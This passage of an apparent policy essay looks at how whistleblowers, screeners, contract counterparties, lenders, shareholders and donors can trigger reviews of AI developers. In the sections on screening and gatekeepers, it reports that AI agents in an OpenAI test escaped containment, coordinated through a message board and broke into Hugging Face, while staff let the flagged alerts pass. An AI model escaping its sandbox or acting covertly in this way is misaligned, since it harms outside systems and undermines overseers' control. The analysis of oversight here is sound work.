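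This suggests that a review system open only to official watchdogs would miss a lot. It doesn't show that auditors and regulators are useless, because the study could count only frauds that came out, and inspections may have prevented others. Money also seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers, they accounted for 41% of detections, compared with 14% in other industries. Employees took a risk by speaking up, since 82% of those whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

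Even with these alarms, most fraud seems to go undiscovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. The estimate draws on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose clients suddenly came under extra scrutiny from new auditors. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at around a thousand American companies and found that companies whose staff used those systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may just be better at encouraging reports, but it is still a reason not to treat a large number of reports as proof that a company is badly run.

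It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. An accountant may recognise a false invoice on sight, whereas the evidence of an AI agent's misbehaviour may be in millions of lines of logs that no one reads. Automated monitoring raised the alerts at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and each time the people who received them had to decide how to respond.

### How much screening is worth having

Suppose a review body receives 1,000 reports and only 20 are true. If every report opened a review, 98% of the reviews would find nothing. These figures are made up, but in practice alarms are often mostly false.

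A screener who passes 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones would let through 18 of the 20 true reports and 98 of the 980 false ones. Only about 16% of the resulting 116 reviews would be well founded, because false reports outnumber true ones 49 to 1 before screening.

If a second, independent screener with the same accuracy must also approve each report, an average of 16.2 true reports and 9.8 false ones get through. About 62% of the reviews are then well founded, but the process misses nearly 4 of the 20 true cases instead of 2.

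The two screeners could also work as alternatives, so that anyone turned away by one can try the other. Almost every true report would then get through, but so would many more false ones.

| Arrangement | Reviews opened | True cases reviewed, out of 20 | Share of reviews well founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| One screener | 116 | 18 | 16% |
| Two screeners, both must approve | 26 | 16.2 | 62% |
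| Two screeners, either can approve | 206 | 19.8 | 10% |

Requiring both approvals avoids about 88 baseless reviews compared with using one screener, but misses 1.8 more true cases, or one for every 49 baseless reviews avoided. If a review means a few days of reading logs, 49 baseless reviews are probably worth doing to catch another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. If each review brought a $1.4 billion pause, as in the earlier SpaceX example, the 49 reviews would waste about $69 billion. A light screen therefore makes sense for opening a review, as long as pauses face a separate, stricter test.

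This assumes that the screeners make unrelated mistakes. Two managers in the same company, under the same pressure to finish a model, would tend to misjudge the same reports, so the second manager would make less difference under either arrangement.

### When a gatekeeper sits on an alarm

The main argument against making observers go through a gatekeeper to start a review is that the gatekeeper can dismiss a true alarm, and nobody else may find out until after the harm has happened. OpenAI's on-call staff were effectively gatekeepers when they let the test run on 27 June, two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

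Stopping the test might not have prevented the break-in. When responders did take the affected system offline on 5 July, agents found another way out of the rebuilt version within days. But a wider review in June might have uncovered the message board and kept the tests from resuming so soon.

A deadline helps if missing it has a consequence. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that it expects staff called in for its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with a chemical weapons inspection, the pause goes ahead unless someone can justify stopping it. Had this rule been in force on 27 June, that day's alert should have led to a pause, provided the monitoring system had rated it as severe, because the staff knew the activity was real. Deciding which alerts count as severe is now a form of gatekeeping. The rule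 is also internal to OpenAI, so no outsider can insist that staff follow it.

Written reasons make a refusal easier to challenge. Charnock and colleagues recommend that an AI company give outside evaluators working inside it any information they request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should then tell them. A written note of why the 27 June test could continue would have given the responders of 5 July something to check. But writing reasons takes time. In the example with one screener, 884 reports fail, and explaining each refusal for 15 minutes would take 221 hours, or five and a half working weeks. A short standard reply would be enough for most of them, with fuller reasons for reports that include real evidence.

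Another remedy is to let people take their reports past the gatekeeper. Charnock and colleagues suggest that serious or unresolved concerns should go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if other mechanisms fail. Auditors already escalate concerns in similar steps. In the table, opening this route to everyone adds about 50 reviews for each extra true case. Limiting it to reports that the gatekeeper has left unanswered past a deadline would reduce the number of extra reviews and give the gatekeeper a reason to reply. It wouldn't help someone who received a prompt but mistaken refusal, so reports of severe danger should probably qualify even if the gatekeeper has replied. Whoever receives the reports also needs different incentives from the gatekeeper's, or they will make the same mistakes.

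None of these remedies helps if the observer is too frightened to report. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first US law to regulate developers of frontier AI models. Since January 2026, the law has barred these developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose certain dangers, and from using contracts or policies to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. Those rules require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a broken model commitment may be protected even without proof of imminent disaster.

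If a covered employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, update the reporter every month on the investigation and inform their officers and directors every quarter. A manager who wanted to suppress a report would therefore have to mislead the reporter every month and would have trouble hiding the report from the board.

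SB 53 still leaves wide gaps. Its special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the message board would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Protected disclosures can go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law also doesn't require the attorney general to open a review in response.

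SB 53 therefore protects observers but does not entitle them to start a review. It would probably have made little difference on 27 June, when a machine raised the alarm and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was afraid to pass it on. The staff who received the alarm misjudged it, and a requirement to pause until they had ruled out danger would have been more useful than protection from dismissal.

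## What can the parties to compute and model contracts demand of each other?

A company that contracts with an AI developer is better placed to start a review than an employee protected by SB 53, because the contract usually entitles the company to request information, complain about a breach and take a dispute to a neutral third party. But the company can enforce only what the developer promised it, and it may find it easier to leave the contract than to pursue a dispute.

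### From a request for information to termination

Contract disputes usually begin with a request for information. The *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, requires CoreWeave to explain its security standards on request. If CoreWeave suspends the service, it must tell OpenAI immediately and share everything it knows about the cause. OpenAI must report a security incident that affects CoreWeave within 72 hours and answer reasonable requests for information about it.

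A right to audit is stronger, because it lets one side inspect the other's records instead of relying on a written answer. It is most useful when the amount owed depends on a count. Suppose that in 2036 Anthropic believes it has spent $107 billion of the $110 billion it promised Amazon, while Amazon's records show $104 billion. Anthropic would owe $3 billion by its own count and $6 billion by Amazon's. An auditor with access to the usage logs and invoices could determine which figure was right.

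A supplier can learn much less from its information rights about model commitments than about compute commitments. CoreWeave is not allowed to look at the data OpenAI keeps on CoreWeave's machines unless the law requires it. It could see how much capacity a training run used, but probably not whether OpenAI had skipped a safety test. OpenAI has good reason to insist on this restriction, since a supplier that could read its data could also copy it.

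If the information reveals a problem, the next step is a notice of breach, which tells the other side in writing what it did wrong. That side then has a set time to cure the breach (put it right) before it faces further consequences. Google's contract to rent about 110,000 chips from SpaceX includes such a period. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September 2026, with a month's grace if it was late. After that, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips and pay proportionately less than the full $920 million a month. If SpaceX had delivered only 88,000, for example, Google could have kept those for $736 million a month.

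A notice of breach starts a limited review, in which the accused company examines its own conduct and the accuser decides whether the repair is good enough. If they disagree, many contracts send the dispute to a neutral outsider. An expert answers a technical or accounting question, such as how many working chips SpaceX delivered. An arbitrator, who is more like a private judge, can decide whether a late delivery was serious enough to end the contract. This is the fullest review a contract normally offers, and either side can usually start it without the other's further consent because both agreed to it in advance.

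Under one clause of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, if CoreWeave refuses OpenAI a new feature as impracticable and OpenAI disagrees, the two must meet within ten days to agree on an alternative. The clause doesn't provide for anyone to decide if they can't agree.

Whether terminating a contract involves a review depends on the grounds. A company that terminates for breach may have to prove the breach afterwards, because the other side can sue or go to arbitration. A company that can terminate on notice needs no reason, so the only thing to review is normally whether it gave notice properly.

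Suspension can hurt a customer as badly as termination while it lasts, and CoreWeave has given two customers very different protection against it. CoreWeave can suspend OpenAI's service only on listed grounds, such as a court order, a regulator's binding demand or an event outside its control, and OpenAI generally doesn't pay for the lost service. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta lets CoreWeave limit the service at its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, network security or a government order, and CoreWeave owes Meta nothing for doing so, which leaves Meta much less to contest. Neither contract lists harm caused by the customer's AI models among these grounds.

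### How Anthropic can leave its suppliers

Anthropic can leave SpaceX far more easily than it can leave its three large cloud suppliers. The SpaceX agreements, which the companies signed and amended between May and October 2026, run into 2029 and cap spending at $120.5 billion. According to IBTimes UK, neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can end the relevant agreement with 90 days' written notice. Infobae calculates that the earliest end dates are around the end of April and the end of June.

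The ceiling is a poor guide to how much SpaceX can count on receiving. Even if Anthropic paid the full $3.1 billion every month from December through June, the total would be $21.7 billion, or 18% of the ceiling.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice after the initial period |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | Mostly cannot, except for a serious uncured breach |
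| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon materially breaches |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft materially breaches and fails to cure |

The Google and Microsoft amounts come from the September draft prospectus that CNA described. Infobae reports that the updated prospectus still describes all three cloud contracts as mostly non-cancellable.

To end its contract with Microsoft early, Anthropic would have to show that Microsoft had seriously broken the contract and failed to fix the breach. Microsoft could contest every part of that, so the notices, the records and the neutral decision would matter a great deal. To end its contract with SpaceX, Anthropic would only have to send a letter and wait. An easy exit gives both companies less reason to find out what went wrong, and the public might never learn why the contract ended. But it has an advantage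 for safety, because Anthropic could stop paying SpaceX within months if it paused its models for a long time.

### Can SpaceX reclaim the compute if Claude harms humanity?

Just after the companies announced their deal in May 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that SpaceX also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

The published descriptions of the contracts don't include such a right. It was missing from the press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contained it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on the agreements from SpaceX's prospectus, which covers the price, the term and the 90-day notice, but not harm. The terms that reporters took from Anthropic's prospectus in October and November don't mention harm either.

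That makes the right doubtful but doesn't rule it out, because a prospectus only summarises a contract. Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* points out that SpaceX's prospectus had left out the 180 days. The prospectus could have left out a harm clause too. A July instalment of Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that the federal securities regulator's staff asked SpaceX in late May whether it had considered filing the agreement itself.

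If the right does exist, Musk would presumably decide what counts as harming humanity, as Willison (2026) observed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. Musk had already made one such judgement before agreeing to the lease, when he spent time with senior Anthropic staff to understand how they made Claude good for humanity, and was impressed. He started that review, carried it out and decided the outcome. That may be a reasonable way to choose a customer, but it is a bad way to decide whether to cut one off, especially as SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude.

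How far Anthropic could challenge a decision to reclaim compute would depend on the contract's exact wording. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) describes a similar choice in clauses that require a supplier's consent when a compute contract passes to a new owner. The customer can challenge a refusal if the supplier may not unreasonably withhold consent, but a supplier with sole discretion may ask for concessions in return. A right to reclaim compute only on reasonable grounds would likewise let Anthropic argue before a court or arbitrator that Claude had done no such harm.

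After March 2027 the harm condition would hardly matter, since SpaceX could end either agreement for any reason. A right to reclaim the capacity would add to that power only if it applied during the initial periods or took effect in less than 90 days. Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the capacity back, writing in May that SpaceX might need it "if compute gets super tight". If SpaceX gave notice and cited harm to humanity, nobody would have to check whether that was the real reason.

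How much SpaceX could gain from threatening to leave depends on how scarce chips are. When the deal was worth only $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If chips are scarce, SpaceX could quickly rent the capacity to someone else or train Grok on it, so Anthropic would have to take the threat seriously. But if chips are plentiful, two months without a customer would cost SpaceX $6.2 billion, and Anthropic might instead ask for better terms.

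### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger that was almost as hard to define, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI.

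At first, OpenAI alone could start the process by declaring that it had reached AGI. Microsoft could only contest the declaration, and the charter's definition gave it little basis for doing so. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made a declaration easier to contest because an accountant could examine a profit forecast, though a very profitable system need not be generally intelligent.

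In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could still start the process but could no longer decide the result. It would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist, so it made sense to leave the decision to a third party.

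The announcement didn't mention any right for Microsoft to ask the panel to rule. Microsoft would have had little reason to want one, since it benefited for as long as AGI wasn't declared. Outsiders might have wanted that right, because if OpenAI had built AGI but preferred not to attract regulators' attention, both companies could have stayed silent and nobody else could have called on the panel.

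The trigger disappeared six months later, in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. OpenAI didn't explicitly announce the end of the AGI clause, but Willison read the new terms that way, and the panel seems to have nothing left to decide. Two months before the announcement, the companies had said that the definition and the process were unchanged. The new terms made the companies' finances more predictable but removed an occasion for independent experts to examine whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

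### Why outsiders usually cannot enforce a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft didn't need anyone else's permission to change the clause. In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. Suppose SpaceX had promised Anthropic to limit pollution from its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, where gas turbines initially ran without Clean Air Act permits. Anthropic could enforce that promise or agree to drop it, but the people breathing the air nearby normally couldn't do either. They might still have rights under environmental law.

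The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit. American courts generally let such a person enforce the promise, but not someone who would benefit only incidentally. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term purports to benefit them, unless the contract shows that the parties didn't intend them to be able to enforce it. Either way, the contract must identify them by name, class or description. Many commercial contracts rule this out by stating that no third party may enforce them.

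The 1999 Act also restricts the parties' power to cancel such a term once the outsider has accepted it or, in some cases, relied on it. If OpenAI and Microsoft's contract had given a public AI safety institute the right to call on the AGI panel, a rule like that would have made it harder for them to drop the panel.

Beneficiary terms could matter even more in contracts for using models, because the people a limit protects are rarely the customer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to follow its usage policy. If a customer used Claude for domestic surveillance anyway, the people under surveillance would depend on Anthropic to act. Developers can give themselves a lot of power to act. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses let xAI monitor accounts for violations and close them immediately at its "sole discretion". But a developer with that power may also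 choose to do nothing, or loosen the limit when a large customer presses it, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic. These terms also don't let a customer demand proof that the developer kept its own safety promises.

A beneficiary term could let one named body request the results of a promised safety test and take a refusal to an arbitrator, without entitling outsiders to compensation. Giving every user the same right would be much harder to manage. If a model had 100 million users and one in 100,000 made a request each year, the developer would have to answer 1,000 requests a year. The named body could instead read users' requests first and pursue the few that came with evidence.

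### How much standing should counterparties have?

Counterparties know what the contract promised and lose money when the other side breaks it. SpaceX knows how many working chips it has delivered to Anthropic, while outsiders struggled to learn even the size of Anthropic's commitments. Microsoft would have examined an AGI declaration very closely because a share of OpenAI's revenue was at stake. If companies like these lost the right to start a review, many breaches would go unexamined.

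The same money can also discourage cloud companies from making demands, because one that asked Anthropic to withdraw a model would reduce its own income. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar of the sales they handled in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

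SpaceX has a similar reason to keep going. Anthropic reportedly provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported that by November, Musk was saying Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than four times the total SpaceX expected to have at the end of October. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on SpaceX to report a problem with Claude, though none of this shows that it has ignored one.

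Contracts can also require secrecy. CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to tell anyone, including regulators, about a security incident affecting Meta's data, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI may test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, but it must give CoreWeave the results and generally keep them confidential.

Giving more access to counterparties that are also competitors would create a different problem. Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud suppliers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and Reuters notes that these suppliers can already see its pricing and commercial terms. If Google could demand Anthropic's safety tests, it might do so without any real safety concern and learn about an unreleased model. Sending the tests to a neutral reviewer instead would avoid this.

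It therefore seems right to give counterparties full standing over what they bought or sold, including delivery, payment and security. They should also be free to take evidence about model commitments to a neutral body, despite any confidentiality clause, but they shouldn't judge that evidence themselves. Under a reclaim clause that followed these rules, SpaceX could allege harm, and a panel like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on would decide whether the harm had occurred. Anthropic would keep the capacity in the meantime unless the panel ordered an urgent suspension.

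Someone would still have to pay for a suspension that turned out to be unjustified. One possible rule comes from CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, under which OpenAI doesn't pay for suspended service unless its own breach caused the suspension. If SpaceX obtained a 14-day suspension on those terms and the panel then found no harm, SpaceX would lose about $1.4 billion in fees. The potential loss would discourage SpaceX from using safety as a bargaining tool, but it might also discourage a sincere warning. The panel should therefore be able to waive the penalty when SpaceX had good evidence but was wrong.

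## What can lenders, shareholders and donors demand?

A lender can agree with a developer before lending what information it will get, whereas a supplier such as SpaceX learns about the developer by serving it. The loan agreement lists the accounts, certificates and visits the lender will get and the covenants the borrower must keep. Shareholders rely mostly on company law, and donors on any conditions they attached to their gifts, so both usually see less.

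### How lenders and bondholders act on a breach

Large loans are usually syndicated, meaning that several lenders share the loan on the same terms. One bank, the agent, collects the payments and passes on messages. Every quarter or so, the borrower sends the agent its accounts and a certificate from a senior finance officer confirming that the company has kept its covenants.

Suppose a covenant requires a data-centre company's yearly earnings, after running costs, to be at least 1.2 times its debt payments. If it earns $130 million and has $100 million in debt payments that year, the ratio is 1.3. If earnings fall to $115 million, the ratio is 1.15, so the company has broken the covenant even though it can still make its payments. Lenders call this a technical default because the borrower broke a term without missing a payment.

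Lenders can also inspect the borrower's books and premises, often once a year and more frequently after a default. The borrower must report a default promptly. If a lender notices one first, it can tell the agent, which tells the other lenders. The agent usually has no duty to look for breaches itself.

Many covenants give the borrower some time to fix a breach. After that, lenders holding more than half of the loan can typically waive the breach, often for a fee, or demand early repayment, known as calling the loan. Some changes, such as a lower interest rate, usually need the consent of every lender they affect.

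A bond can have thousands of holders who buy and sell it daily, so a trustee acts for them. A broken covenant often becomes a full default only if the trustee or holders of at least 25% of the bond send the company a notice and the company doesn't fix the problem by a deadline, commonly 60 days. Holders of 25% can then demand repayment of the whole bond.

A bondholder generally can't sue alone, because most bonds contain a no-action clause. Under a typical clause, the holder must first notify the trustee, get support from holders of 25% of the bonds, offer to cover the trustee's costs and give it about 60 days to act. Even then, holders of a majority of the bonds can block the lawsuit by giving the trustee contrary instructions. The main exception is that each holder can sue alone for overdue payments.

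Suppose five lenders hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a loan, and the 10% lender spots a breach. It can alert the others through the agent but can't demand early repayment. The two largest lenders can, because together they hold 55%. If the same five held a bond instead, the two smallest would together hold exactly 25%, enough to demand repayment.

| Share held | Fewest allies needed to call the loan | Fewest allies needed to call the bond |
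|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 15% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |

The two smallest bondholders might still not get their money, because the two largest could usually waive the breach and cancel the demand unless the company had missed a payment. Starting enforcement is therefore fairly easy under the bond, but a majority can usually stop it, whereas the loan requires a majority even to start.

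Neither arrangement gives the 10% lender a neutral review. The agent and the trustee carry out instructions, and the lenders judge for themselves whether the breach matters. A borrower that denies breaking a covenant has to persuade the lenders or go to court.

### What lenders to AI data centres can check

The borrower behind an AI data centre is often a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* describes how Meta financed its Hyperion site in Louisiana this way. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. The company borrowed about $27 billion and leases the data centre to Meta.

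Hyperion's lenders deal with a special-purpose company rather than with Meta, the AI developer. They can ask that company about construction and rent, but its covenants would not normally cover how Meta tests its models. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) reports that the lease runs for four years at a time, so Meta can also leave fairly early. To reassure investors, Meta guaranteed up to $28 billion of the data centre's value, which gives them less reason to worry about whether Meta will still need the building.

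Other lenders take the chips as security. According to Quinn Emanuel, CoreWeave's 2024 loan of up to $7.5 billion was secured on its chips and customer contracts and had an average interest rate of about 11%. If CoreWeave failed to pay, the lenders could take the chips and the customers' payments. But chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so lenders also need to know who is renting the chips and for how long.

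That matters more for CoreWeave's newer debt. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that an August loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. For roughly the last two years of the loan, the lenders need customers to renew or CoreWeave to find new ones at similar prices.

Quarterly accounts are slow for a business like this, and some lenders now monitor the contracts as they run. Clifford Chance describes deals in which lenders can stop advancing money or demand early repayment if service quality falls. Customers may be entitled to withhold payment when the service is poor, so lenders want to know about problems before payments stop.

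On large construction projects, lenders commonly hire an independent engineer. The borrower draws the loan in stages, and the engineer checks the work before each payment. If the borrower asks for $200 million for a finished cooling system and the engineer finds only half of it installed, the lenders can withhold the money until the borrower finishes the job. Each request for money starts a review, so no lender has to notice a breach or win a vote first.

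Lenders can use satellite images to check construction without the borrower's cooperation. The credit-rating company Moody's used images from the monitoring firm Kayrros and found that construction at a meaningful share of projects didn't match the announced timetable. An image can show whether a building has a roof, but much less about what happens inside. A finished data centre may still need electricity, then tests of its systems, and then the tenant's computers. Moody's treats the images as one input among several, and notes that some tenants have agreed to bear the cost of delays, which protects lenders.

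Anyone who buys the same images could notice that a site is behind schedule. A lender can also demand an explanation from the borrower and, if the delay breaks a covenant, ask for something in return for a waiver.

### What happened when CoreWeave broke its loan terms

CoreWeave went through this process in 2024, when it violated several terms of a $7.6 billion loan, apparently the facility described above, and set off a series of technical defaults. The company disclosed that it had to ask its biggest lender, Blackstone, to amend the terms and waive the defaults, according to TipRanks' *CoreWeave triggered defaults after violating terms of loan, FT says*. The filings database BamSEC lists a "Limited Waiver and Second Amendment to Credit Agreement" among the exhibits to CoreWeave's share prospectus. The title fits this account, but the listing doesn't show which loan it concerns.

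Blackstone had plenty of bargaining power but good reasons not to use all of it. IFR's *CoreWeave’s US$7.5bn financing* reported that Blackstone's commitment was the largest it had ever made to a new loan. Demanding repayment might have bankrupted CoreWeave and left Blackstone and at least eight other investors trying to sell a huge number of chips at once. With a waiver, they continued to receive interest.

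The waiver was probably sensible, because the breach didn't threaten repayment. But the parties settled the matter in private, and the public learned of it only because CoreWeave was selling shares. If the breach had shown that CoreWeave was running its data centres unsafely, a waiver would have solved the lenders' problem without making the data centres safer.

Amending a loan can require broad agreement. Every lender consented to a CoreWeave loan amendment of 31 December 2025, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Such agreement is easier to get when a few large funds hold the debt. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes a $3.1 billion CoreWeave loan from May 2026 as the first publicly syndicated financing of its kind, with lenders free to trade their shares of it. A lender that spots a problem in a loan like this can sell its share instead of persuading lenders it doesn't know to vote.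 The price may fall, which gives some warning of a problem, but nobody is required to investigate the cause.

Bondholders can also sue if they think a company misled them when it sold the bonds, and a no-action clause generally doesn't stop them. Quinn Emanuel notes that bondholders sued Oracle in January 2026 over losses tied to its AI spending. Such a lawsuit can force the disclosure of a lot of evidence, but only after the investors have lost money.

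### Which company records a shareholder can inspect

A shareholder can ask for evidence without waiting for a loss. Fox Rothschild's *Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL)* explains that Section 220 gives this right to any shareholder, regardless of how many shares they own or how long they have owned them. Someone with a single Anthropic share, which cost $83 in the November 2026 offering, can therefore ask.

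The stockholder must make a written demand under oath and in good faith, and describe the purpose and the records they want. The purpose must relate to their interest as a stockholder. Investigating suspected wrongdoing by management can qualify, but the courts expect some credible evidence of it. Someone who bought a share only because they feared a dangerous model would do better to explain how a broken safety promise might also harm the company.

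Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. Mayer Brown's *Books and Records Inspection Under the Amended §220* (2025) lists what a stockholder can now normally see, including:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and the materials given to directors for them;
- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and senior officers.

The list does not include emails between directors or records kept by managers and staff. To get those, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary. The company can also redact unrelated passages and impose reasonable confidentiality rules. Even so, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) finds that court decisions since the change have confirmed that the right is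 a viable tool.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A stockholder with a proper purpose could therefore ask for the committee's minutes and any risk reports it received. But if an engineer skipped a test and nobody told the committee, the minutes would not mention it, and the test logs would be staff records rather than committee records. The message board that OpenAI's agents used would probably have been just as hard to find through such a request.

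Board minutes can help a shareholder even when they record no discussion of a model's risks, because a lawsuit has better grounds if directors approved the model without ever discussing those risks than if they read a warning and decided to go ahead.

### Suing over the duty to balance interests

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' interests with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

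Listing therefore made Anthropic far easier to sue. At the $83 offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion, which is 11,000 times the $2 million that stockholders now need. Because the shares' value on the day the lawsuit starts is what counts, stockholders would need about 24,100 shares at $83 each, or about 17,900 at the opening price of $111.50.

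Investors can pool their shares, so 400 people with $5,000 each could bring a case. But they couldn't win a vote, because the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including shareholder proposals, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors.

Winning in court is harder. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If Anthropic's directors read a report of a serious danger, took expert advice and released the model anyway, a judge would probably have to accept their decision, even if the judge would have held the model back. A board that never asked about the danger would be in a weaker position, because its decision would not be informed.

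Even if stockholders win their case, the directors might not have to pay damages. Unless the directors had a conflict of interest, the law doesn't treat a failure to balance the interests as bad faith or disloyalty, so the company's charter can generally shield them. The stockholders might instead win an order to reconsider the decision. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* notes that very few rulings exist to guide such cases.

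The people whose interests the board must weigh have no claim of their own, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of those interests. A family living beside a polluting data centre would have to find investors willing to sue, and the investors would decide what to ask for.

Those investors might want the opposite of what the family wants. Stockholders' financial interests are part of the balance, so a stockholder could sue, arguing that Anthropic gave too much weight to safety when it paused a model. The broad protection for directors makes that lawsuit hard to win too. According to CNA, OpenAI's charter requires its board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. An OpenAI shareholder who objected to a costly safety pause would therefore have a weaker case than an Anthropic shareholder.

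Public benefit corporations must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well they have served their stated benefit and the people they affect. The report must include objectives, standards and facts, but the law doesn't require the company to have it independently checked or to publish it.

### What Musk v. OpenAI means for donors

Donors generally have no say in how a charity uses a gift once they have made it. State attorneys general are usually responsible for protecting charitable assets. California law also lets a few others sue over misuse, including a charity's current directors and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets. A donor whose gift agreement requires the charity to return the money if it breaks its promise could therefore sue, but a donor who gave without conditions usually couldn't.

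Elon Musk, who backed OpenAI until 2018, sued it over its non-profit mission, claiming that it had deceived him when it accepted his money. A donor who says he was deceived can more easily establish standing, because his complaint is about his own money as well as the charity's direction. Musk's claims reached a jury, so being a donor did not bar him from suing at the outset.

In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had waited too long to sue (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). He had objected to OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation and sued in 2024, before OpenAI completed it in October 2025. A donor who waits to see how a slow change turns out may therefore lose the right to challenge it.

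The verdict leaves open whether a founding mission is an enforceable promise, so other donors would be wise to put their expectations in writing. A donor giving $10 million to an AI laboratory could ask for its safety test results each year, name an arbitrator and require the laboratory to return any unspent money if it stopped testing. The laboratory might refuse these terms, but the donor would find that out before paying.

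The week after the verdict, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general to investigate OpenAI's commitment to buy hardware and infrastructure from the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras's website listed OpenAI's chief executive, president, one director and a co-founder as investors, which the coalition called evidence of self-dealing. The coalition had no power to compel documents itself, but it could ask the attorney general to do so.

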